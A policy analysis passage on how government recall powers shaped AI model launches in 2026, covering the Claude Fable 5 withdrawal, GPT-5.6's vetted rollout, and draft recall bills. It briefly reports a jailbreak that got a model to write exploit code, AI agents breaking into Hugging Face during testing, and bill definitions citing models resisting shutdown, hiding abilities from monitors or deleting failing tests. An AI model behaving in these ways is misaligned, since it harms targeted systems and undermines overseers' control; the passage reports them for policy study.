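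Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Listed companies' devices may also be more widely used, so more faults are found. If investor pressure is the reason, the companies with the most shareholder value to lose from a recall were also the most willing to risk one.

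The FDA's review may itself have weakened the threat of recall. A company that has obtained clearance without clinical evidence can reasonably assume that the agency won't recall the device merely because that evidence is missing. The company only has to worry about a recall if there is proof that something has gone wrong, and if it hasn't tested the device on patients, that proof will usually have to come from hospitals already using it.

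## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the launches that followed

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw an AI model three days after its public launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI let officials vet the first customers for a comparable model. No law required either company to get approval before a launch, so these events are the closest thing to a direct test of the recall argument on AI.

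### The executive order of June 2

Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom it can choose with officials. A developer that used the whole scheme would show its model to the government first, then to those partners, and then to the public.

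The order contains no penalty for a developer that declines. Its disclaimer of licensing means only that the section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement; it does not prohibit agencies from imposing one. Another section preserves the powers departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The scheme is voluntary, but developers have a reason to ask officials because the benchmark is secret. But in June officials had no settled procedure for answering, because the order gave agencies 60 days to design one.

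### Fable 5's three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable came with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

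Anthropic had involved the government before the launch. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers joined the company in spending thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing the news site The Information, reports that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of the planned release. Anthropic had therefore done roughly what a careful firm should do under the recall argument, but the government still directed it to suspend access.

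At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

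Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the letter to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

Anthropic then ran the exploit test on eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government removed one product for something that several others on the market could also do.

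### A licence rule that worked as a recall

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence for something that would not otherwise require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department uses such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors, usually to stop sales to particular Chinese customers. The department doesn't publish the letters, and wider public restrictions often follow. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

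Formally, this was a permission rule, which normally applies before a sale. But Lutnick imposed it with immediate effect on a product already in use, and Anthropic had no licence, so it worked like an emergency airworthiness directive. The FAA, however, has to find an unsafe condition before it issues a directive, while Anthropic had to work out what the government wanted fixed from conversations with officials.

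The letter led to a full recall only because Anthropic did not verify its customers' nationality. If it had, it could have kept selling to Americans. Other developers now have a reason to build such checks, which would reduce the sales they lose under a similar order and so weaken the threat of one.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal basis and several doubts about it. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on goods that foreign military intelligence services might obtain.

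An AI model may not be something the department can control. Export rules cover "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered model weights but not models as such.

The department also has to show that customers who use a model over the internet are receiving an export. It told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department lacks that power now.

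The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement also covered users in Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but objects to the order's reach. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise calls the use of export law to restrict the "mere usage" of a model unprecedented.

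Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority. Anthropic complied and negotiated. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, when its latest valuation was above $900 billion (Fortune (2026)), and a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the dispute. Doubtful legal authority weakens the threat of a recall much less when the firm can't wait for a court to rule.

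### Clearance for OpenAI's customers

While Fable was still off the market, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

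Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. In The Decoder's stronger account, which again cites The Information, Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without agreement from more agencies, although the company had already shared its plans with senior officials.

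OpenAI launched the limited preview two days later. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The company's public description was milder. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI would share customers' names and the government would give feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and said it was accepting the terms as the "strongest path to broader availability".

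That is close to the reasoning in the earlier worked example. The preview lasted 13 days, and Fable's users were without it for 19. If only lost days mattered, waiting would have had to cut the chance of a recall by more than 68 percentage points (13 divided by 19) to be worthwhile, which seems implausible. But when OpenAI made its decision, Fable was still off the market and nobody knew for how long. If the company feared a 90-day shutdown, a reduction of about 14 points would have been enough. The threatened penalties and the possibility of losing customers to a rival would have lowered that figure further.

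OpenAI was planning another two weeks of testing by human experts before the general launch, so some of the 13 days may not have delayed it.

### The terms of Fable's return

On June 26, the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable remained off the market until Anthropic restored it on July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

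Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see what standard Fable had failed to meet on June 12.

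The terms for later models matter more to the recall argument. In a passage quoted by AEI, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The company had also agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

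Anthropic's version gives the government a smaller role than Lutnick's wording, which gives officials some part in the releases themselves. The company promised officials earlier access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and the safeguards before a broad release. It described its promises as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation. It said nothing about needing officials' consent, but a government that can test a model before launch and reimpose controls afterwards may not need a formal veto.

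Anthropic also asked for a common way to judge "jailbreaks", techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, because companies and governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score low on at least the first criterion. If the government published the score that would trigger an order, developers would have less need to consult it.

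### Whether officials were granting permission

On July 7 a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" for the general launch of GPT-5.6. CAISI had tested the model further, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

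The first part is correct about the law. But de facto approval is approval that no law requires, so the absence of a legal requirement can't refute the claim. The second part is harder to reconcile with what other officials had said. A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*.

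OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and praised the government's technical ability (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). A licensing agency that asks for changes before approving a product has much the same effect, but an outside security consultant could too, if the company found the advice useful. Altman's remarks don't show which changes OpenAI would have refused if it had felt free to.

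Will Rinehart of AEI calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI research lab, had described a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Both descriptions seem to me to fit GPT-5.6 in the ordinary sense of the words, because OpenAI had a finished model and would have preferred to sell it more widely, but held back while officials vetted its customers.

 

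Carpenter's stricter definition of approval fits less well, since nobody outside the government knew what test results would be enough.

### What was already happening before June 12

The order against Anthropic came before OpenAI's limited launch but may not have caused it. Officials alarmed by new models' hacking abilities could have both recalled Fable and asked OpenAI to limit its launch, even if OpenAI did not fear a recall.

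Much of the government's involvement began before the order. Anthropic introduced the first Mythos model in early April through Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to strengthen their software. That project led the White House to rethink its AI policy, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. On May 5, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, so every major American developer was now taking part, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments (SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026)).

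Officials had also spent weeks arguing over how restrictive and how mandatory the executive order should be. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony on May 21 over worries about American competitiveness, and that the period for government review shrank from a proposed 90 days to 30. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found it nearly identical to the signed text. The plan for early access and trusted partners therefore existed three weeks before anyone recalled a model.

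OpenAI was already discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration before Anthropic switched off Fable. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that officials were becoming more heavy-handed. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, also says "informal" licensing began with the arrival of Mythos, not with the recall.

Still, launches did change after June 12. Anthropic let the government test Fable, then released it to the public on a date Anthropic chose. Seventeen days later OpenAI, which had also shown officials its model, released it only to customers the officials had vetted. The official who pressed Altman to wait had also signed the letter to Anthropic, and Altman could see what had happened to Anthropic after it launched without every agency's agreement.

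Most likely, concern about Mythos led to the testing, and the recall made the government's next request much harder to refuse. OpenAI might have agreed even without the recall, to keep the goodwill of the same officials, and it may have had less reason than Anthropic to fear a recall. The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. If that dispute contributed to the recall, as some observers suspected, a rival on better terms with the administration could reasonably have thought its own risk was lower.

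### Launches from August to November

The voluntary scheme took shape in August, but the government kept most of it secret. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the scheme covered, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. Only a handful of companies had attended the briefing, and smaller developers worried that the scheme would favour large ones. If launching safely depends on a meeting with officials, a company that can't get one is worse off than it would be under a licensing law, which would at least let it apply.

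Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements after meeting the leading developers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that even the companies at the briefing were unsure how to engage the government and how long a review would take.

| Model | Launch | Known government role | Limits at launch |
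|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | Tested safeguards beforehand; recalled the model on June 12 | Safeguards chosen by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview June 26, general release July 9 | Tested the model, asked for a limited preview and vetted customers | A small group of partners for 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | OpenAI told officials that it would delay | Businesses first; strongest hacking features for selected testers |
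| GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back in September | None reported | Not released |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Anthropic had promised early access to major new models | None on who could use it; Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations |

GPT-6 Astra is the most informative of the later cases because OpenAI delayed it and explained why at length. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023. The rules required stronger safeguards before OpenAI continued. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that the company had already made the decision itself.

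OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a further reason. During an earlier hacking test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved security. It then confirmed that Astra was at the critical level. In tests by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it.

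OpenAI kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It released the model on September 3, at first only to businesses (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions government clearance. CAISI may well have tested the model under its existing agreement. But OpenAI had openly attributed the limits on GPT-5.6 to the government and complained about them, so it would probably have mentioned a similar request.

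This fits poorly with the claim that a licensing system had taken hold in June. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-5.6 had not reached the critical level, because it found the beginnings of browser exploits but never produced a working one. Astra was clearly more dangerous, yet the visible pressure from government was weaker. Officials may have seen enough in private. Or OpenAI may have already restrained itself so much that officials had nothing left to ask for, in which case fear of a recall could still have influenced the company. But the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's own rules are enough to explain the delay without that fear.

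Later in September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). An outsider who knew only that a finished model had not been released might have blamed the government.

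Restraint of this kind lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others carried on. A developer can't change a licensing law or the terms of a recall order on its own.

On November 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 to all users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 to apply through Anthropic's own verification programmes, whereas in June Lutnick had exempted Mythos users by letter. Anthropic's June promise would have required it to give officials early access to Fable 5.2 if the model advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. A smooth launch is consistent with officials having tested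 the model and been satisfied, or with their having taken little interest. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether Anthropic was ready to launch sooner and waited for them.

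## Recall powers over AI models in law and in draft bills

In June 2026 the Commerce Department adapted an export rule to take a model off the market, because Congress had never passed a recall power for AI. A dedicated recall law could set out the grounds for a recall, the evidence officials need and how long an order lasts. These details determine whether developers can release a model without first getting approval, and they differ a good deal between the law in force in Europe and the American draft bills.

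### The European Union's power

The EU's AI Act does not require approval of a general-purpose model before its release. Developers of the most powerful models must notify the European Commission, test them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with these duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on recall omits that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission needs less evidence to order a recall than to demand better safeguards, though a court might apply the stricter test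 to both.

The Commission formally "requests" these measures, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the power much closer to mandatory recall than the FDA's requests are. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers on systemic risk legally binding. Anthropic's June negotiations with the Commerce Department ended in a similar bargain, but no law provided for it.

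The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers have been in force for only four months, so it is too early to tell whether developers now consult the Commission before they launch. They have reason to, because the recall test is vague. They must also produce evidence about their models whether or not they fear a recall.

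### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Department of Homeland Security could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred.

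Such an incident could be a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, or hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism. It could also be unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The last kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill seems to leave developers free to launch, because a model that nobody has used yet will usually have no incidents. But its definition of loss of control has no minimum level of harm, so a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make a program appear to work might meet it. Once a model had millions of users, officials could probably find a covered incident if they wanted one. The main limit on them is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

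The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it may not cover the incident that preceded it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors acted days after the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI said had occurred during an internal evaluation. The bill describes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. A model that reaches another company's systems has arguably left that environment, but OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

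The department probably couldn't have used this power against Fable 5 in June. Amazon's researchers were testing the model, and it did what they wanted. The bill mainly addresses systems that escape human control and does little about people who cause harm with a model that follows instructions.

An order would have no expiry date. The company could petition the department within 48 hours, and the petition would fail if officials did not answer within five days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no standard of proof. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

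### The FRONTIER Act

In early June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. According to LawAI, one section would have independent companies regularly audit how well AI developers control risks, in a system that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would run. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds that CAISI would receive $100 million a year.

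The same two members then turned part of that plan into a separate bill, as Rep. Obernolte's office explains in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed recall power of the American texts, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

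A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is weaker than it seems, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. A Secretary who thought a model might eventually help someone build a biological weapon could say that the risk was already present. The decision would then depend on what counts as "material", which the bill does not define.

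#### From a provisional order to a court

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding. Every order must state what would end it. The developer can apply for its removal at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

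The developer can also ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but an official chosen by the Secretary can run the hearing. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge considering whether the evidence justified them.

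#### Approval after a recall

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any modified version of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a developer from evading the order with a trivial change, but it also means a developer that retrains its model to remove the danger can't release the new version until the Secretary lifts the order. The FAA gained the same control over Boeing's repaired aircraft when it grounded the 737 MAX.

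The Secretary could also issue an order while a model was still in development or used only by the developer's staff. That would make the power a veto as well as a recall, although officials would have to justify an order and developers would not need permission to launch.

#### Closing off other routes

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this procedure the "exclusive means" by which federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another export-control order on that ground would be unenforceable. An official might avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign intelligence services, though the bill also covers orders for which catastrophic risk is only part of the basis, if that part is substantial.

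Informal requests would be harder to stop. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and making such requests unenforceable would change little because nobody can enforce them now.

### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill whose text is not public. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

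US senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would shift some of the burden of proof to the developer. A company that might have to provide this proof at short notice would be wise to gather it before launch.

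By late September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Anthropic had earlier objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the news service Newsquawk.

In October Anthropic circulated its own draft. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) says the draft uses nearly the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable" and "imminent", and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department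 could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. The judge would sit in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

In June, Anthropic had seemed to want a stronger power. Quartz (2026) reported that it had called for mandatory independent testing and legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The standard then was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A risk can be significant without being imminent, so the October draft would cover fewer models.

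*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained the leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The company has an obvious interest in a high threshold, because it lost its newest models for weeks under a vague one. Its draft might still be better than the existing arrangement, in which officials chose the threshold themselves and did not publish it.

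| Text | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Time limit | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Recall is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | None stated for recall | None stated | EU courts can review fines | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland Security | None stated | None | Petition to the department; federal appeals court | Introduced July 23 |
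| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Written finding for a final order; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Hearing in the department; court after a final order | Introduced July 23 and sent to House committees |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The government; details unsettled | Not public | Not public | Federal court | Stalled in September |
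| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Company promised revisions in October |
| Great American AI Act | Regular audits, with no required decision on release | Independent auditors, under CAISI | Adequacy of risk controls | Not reported | Not reported | Discussion draft; partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |

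### How the wording affects a launch

A developer has plenty of reason to ask officials before launching a model under the European test of what is "necessary and appropriate", but much less under Anthropic's draft, because a developer can usually tell that its model is far from causing a billion dollars of damage.

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would make developers report several kinds of incident that need not involve any harm, including loss of control, but would let the government act only on large events. Because of this high threshold, officials might know that a model had caused a series of smaller accidents but be unable to suspend it. If each accident injured 40 people, none would reach the threshold, although officials could argue that together they made a bigger one foreseeable.

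Published tests let developers check their own models, but the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk, officials must apply them in a technical assessment before making a finding; otherwise, they can skip the assessment. A duty to publish would remove this incentive and give developers less need to ask officials about their models.

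Expiry dates on recall orders also affect whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a developer cares only about lost days and could reduce its risk of a recall by waiting 13 days, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. If an order can last at most 45 days, the developer should wait only if doing so cuts the chance of an order by more than about 29 percentage points (13 divided by 45). If it expects a 90-day order to follow the first, it could lose 135 days, so a cut of about 10 points is enough. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act could last indefinitely, so an even smaller cut might justify waiting.

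It also matters whether a recall order is reviewed before or after the model is withdrawn. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay on sale until a judge ruled against it. The developer would keep earning money and have less to fear from a launch, but the public would be exposed to the model in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would come off the market before the review. That protects people better if the Secretary is right, but even a badly supported order would be expensive for the developer.

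Officials who bear the burden of proof still need a way to get evidence. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that only very large developers would have independent auditors judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Other large developers would need an audit of whether they followed their own published rules. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

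California's law on frontier models, SB 53, instead lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). This gives officials information about companies without requiring them to seek permission. The FRONTIER Act includes similar duties at the federal level but would stop states from imposing new ones.

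Officials would also need staff to use the information. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out. If developers share that view, the threat of a recall will be weak, even if Congress has written the power well.

### Third Way and Cato

Third Way would prefer an explicit approval requirement to a recall power that might become one by accident. Under its plan, each new frontier model would have to pass an independent safety review before release. Third Way objects that neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires anyone to decide whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

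Third Way denies that its proposal would give the government a new veto over releases, writing that a standing veto "is already the status quo". If officials can already stop a launch, a law could at least make them treat companies equally and explain their decisions. Third Way wants decisions to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, with early access for those who defend critical infrastructure. CAISI could carry out the reviews, with funding of at least $100 million a year, or leave them to licensed private auditors.

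Third Way acknowledges that government reviews can take years and that a White House could misuse control over releases. Private auditors might avoid some of that interference, but developers would pay them, so they might approve releases too readily. Third Way also wrongly lists cars among the products that the United States vets before sale.

Some safety groups want more than a recall power. In a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by government and more examination of models before deployment. They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law, which the FRONTIER Act would partly prevent.

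In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues against approval in any form. He expects it to lead to political retaliation and to regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the agency that regulates them. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because people use it to produce speech that officials may dislike. But he considers the informal system worse than formal licensing, since a licensing law would require officials to give public reasons and would allow appeals. He wants Congress to limit intervention to significant risks and subject it to constitutional checks.

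Anthropic had cooperated with the voluntary tests and still lost its models in the June order. This is evidence that cooperation offered little protection, which makes asking for clearance less worthwhile. Londoño notes Anthropic's cooperation but goes too far in concluding from the order that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation.

Third Way and Londoño both want Congress to replace the informal system with published rules. They disagree about models that nobody has yet shown to be safe or dangerous. Third Way would keep such a model off the market until the review was complete. A law of the kind Londoño wants would presumably let it launch and allow officials to intervene only if they could point to a significant risk.

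### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that blocks speech or publication before it happens, rather than punishing it afterward. The First Amendment makes American courts very reluctant to allow one. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that the government can defend a classic prior restraint only by showing that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

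This matters only if releasing a model counts as speech, which is unsettled. The closest case is *Bernstein v. United States*, about an academic who needed a State Department licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court held in 1996 that source code was speech. An appeals panel later ruled for him too, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, so the case left no binding precedent.

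Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with the model, but not its weights. Even if the amendment does apply, they expect courts to treat an approval system for models as an administrative prior restraint and so allow it. Courts accept some restraints of this kind if the procedure protects the speaker.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, sets out the usual protections. The censor must go to court promptly and prove its case there, and can hold up the film only briefly in the meantime.

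A recall order could be a prior restraint even if officials issue it after a model's launch. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), officials acted against a newspaper because of issues it had already published, but the Supreme Court treated the ban on future issues as a prior restraint. If running a model for customers is speech, an order to switch it off also prevents future speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship. The law already accepts a version of the recall argument for speech, because the Court considered how the distributors reacted to the threat as well as whether they formally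 needed permission.

But the fear of a later penalty does not by itself make a law a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Court refused to apply the doctrine when the government seized an adult-entertainment dealer's business as punishment for selling obscene material, even though such seizures might frighten other sellers. A published recall standard that developers merely take into account would therefore probably survive a prior-restraint challenge. A recall order or a private warning not to launch is easier to challenge.

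Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* protections, because the department would have to go to a judge before suspending a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days before a judge examined the evidence for it, and the developer would then have to sue. The court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a more deferential standard than judges usually apply to restrictions on speech. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit, but it is mainly about what systems do, so a court may be less inclined to see an order under it as censorship.

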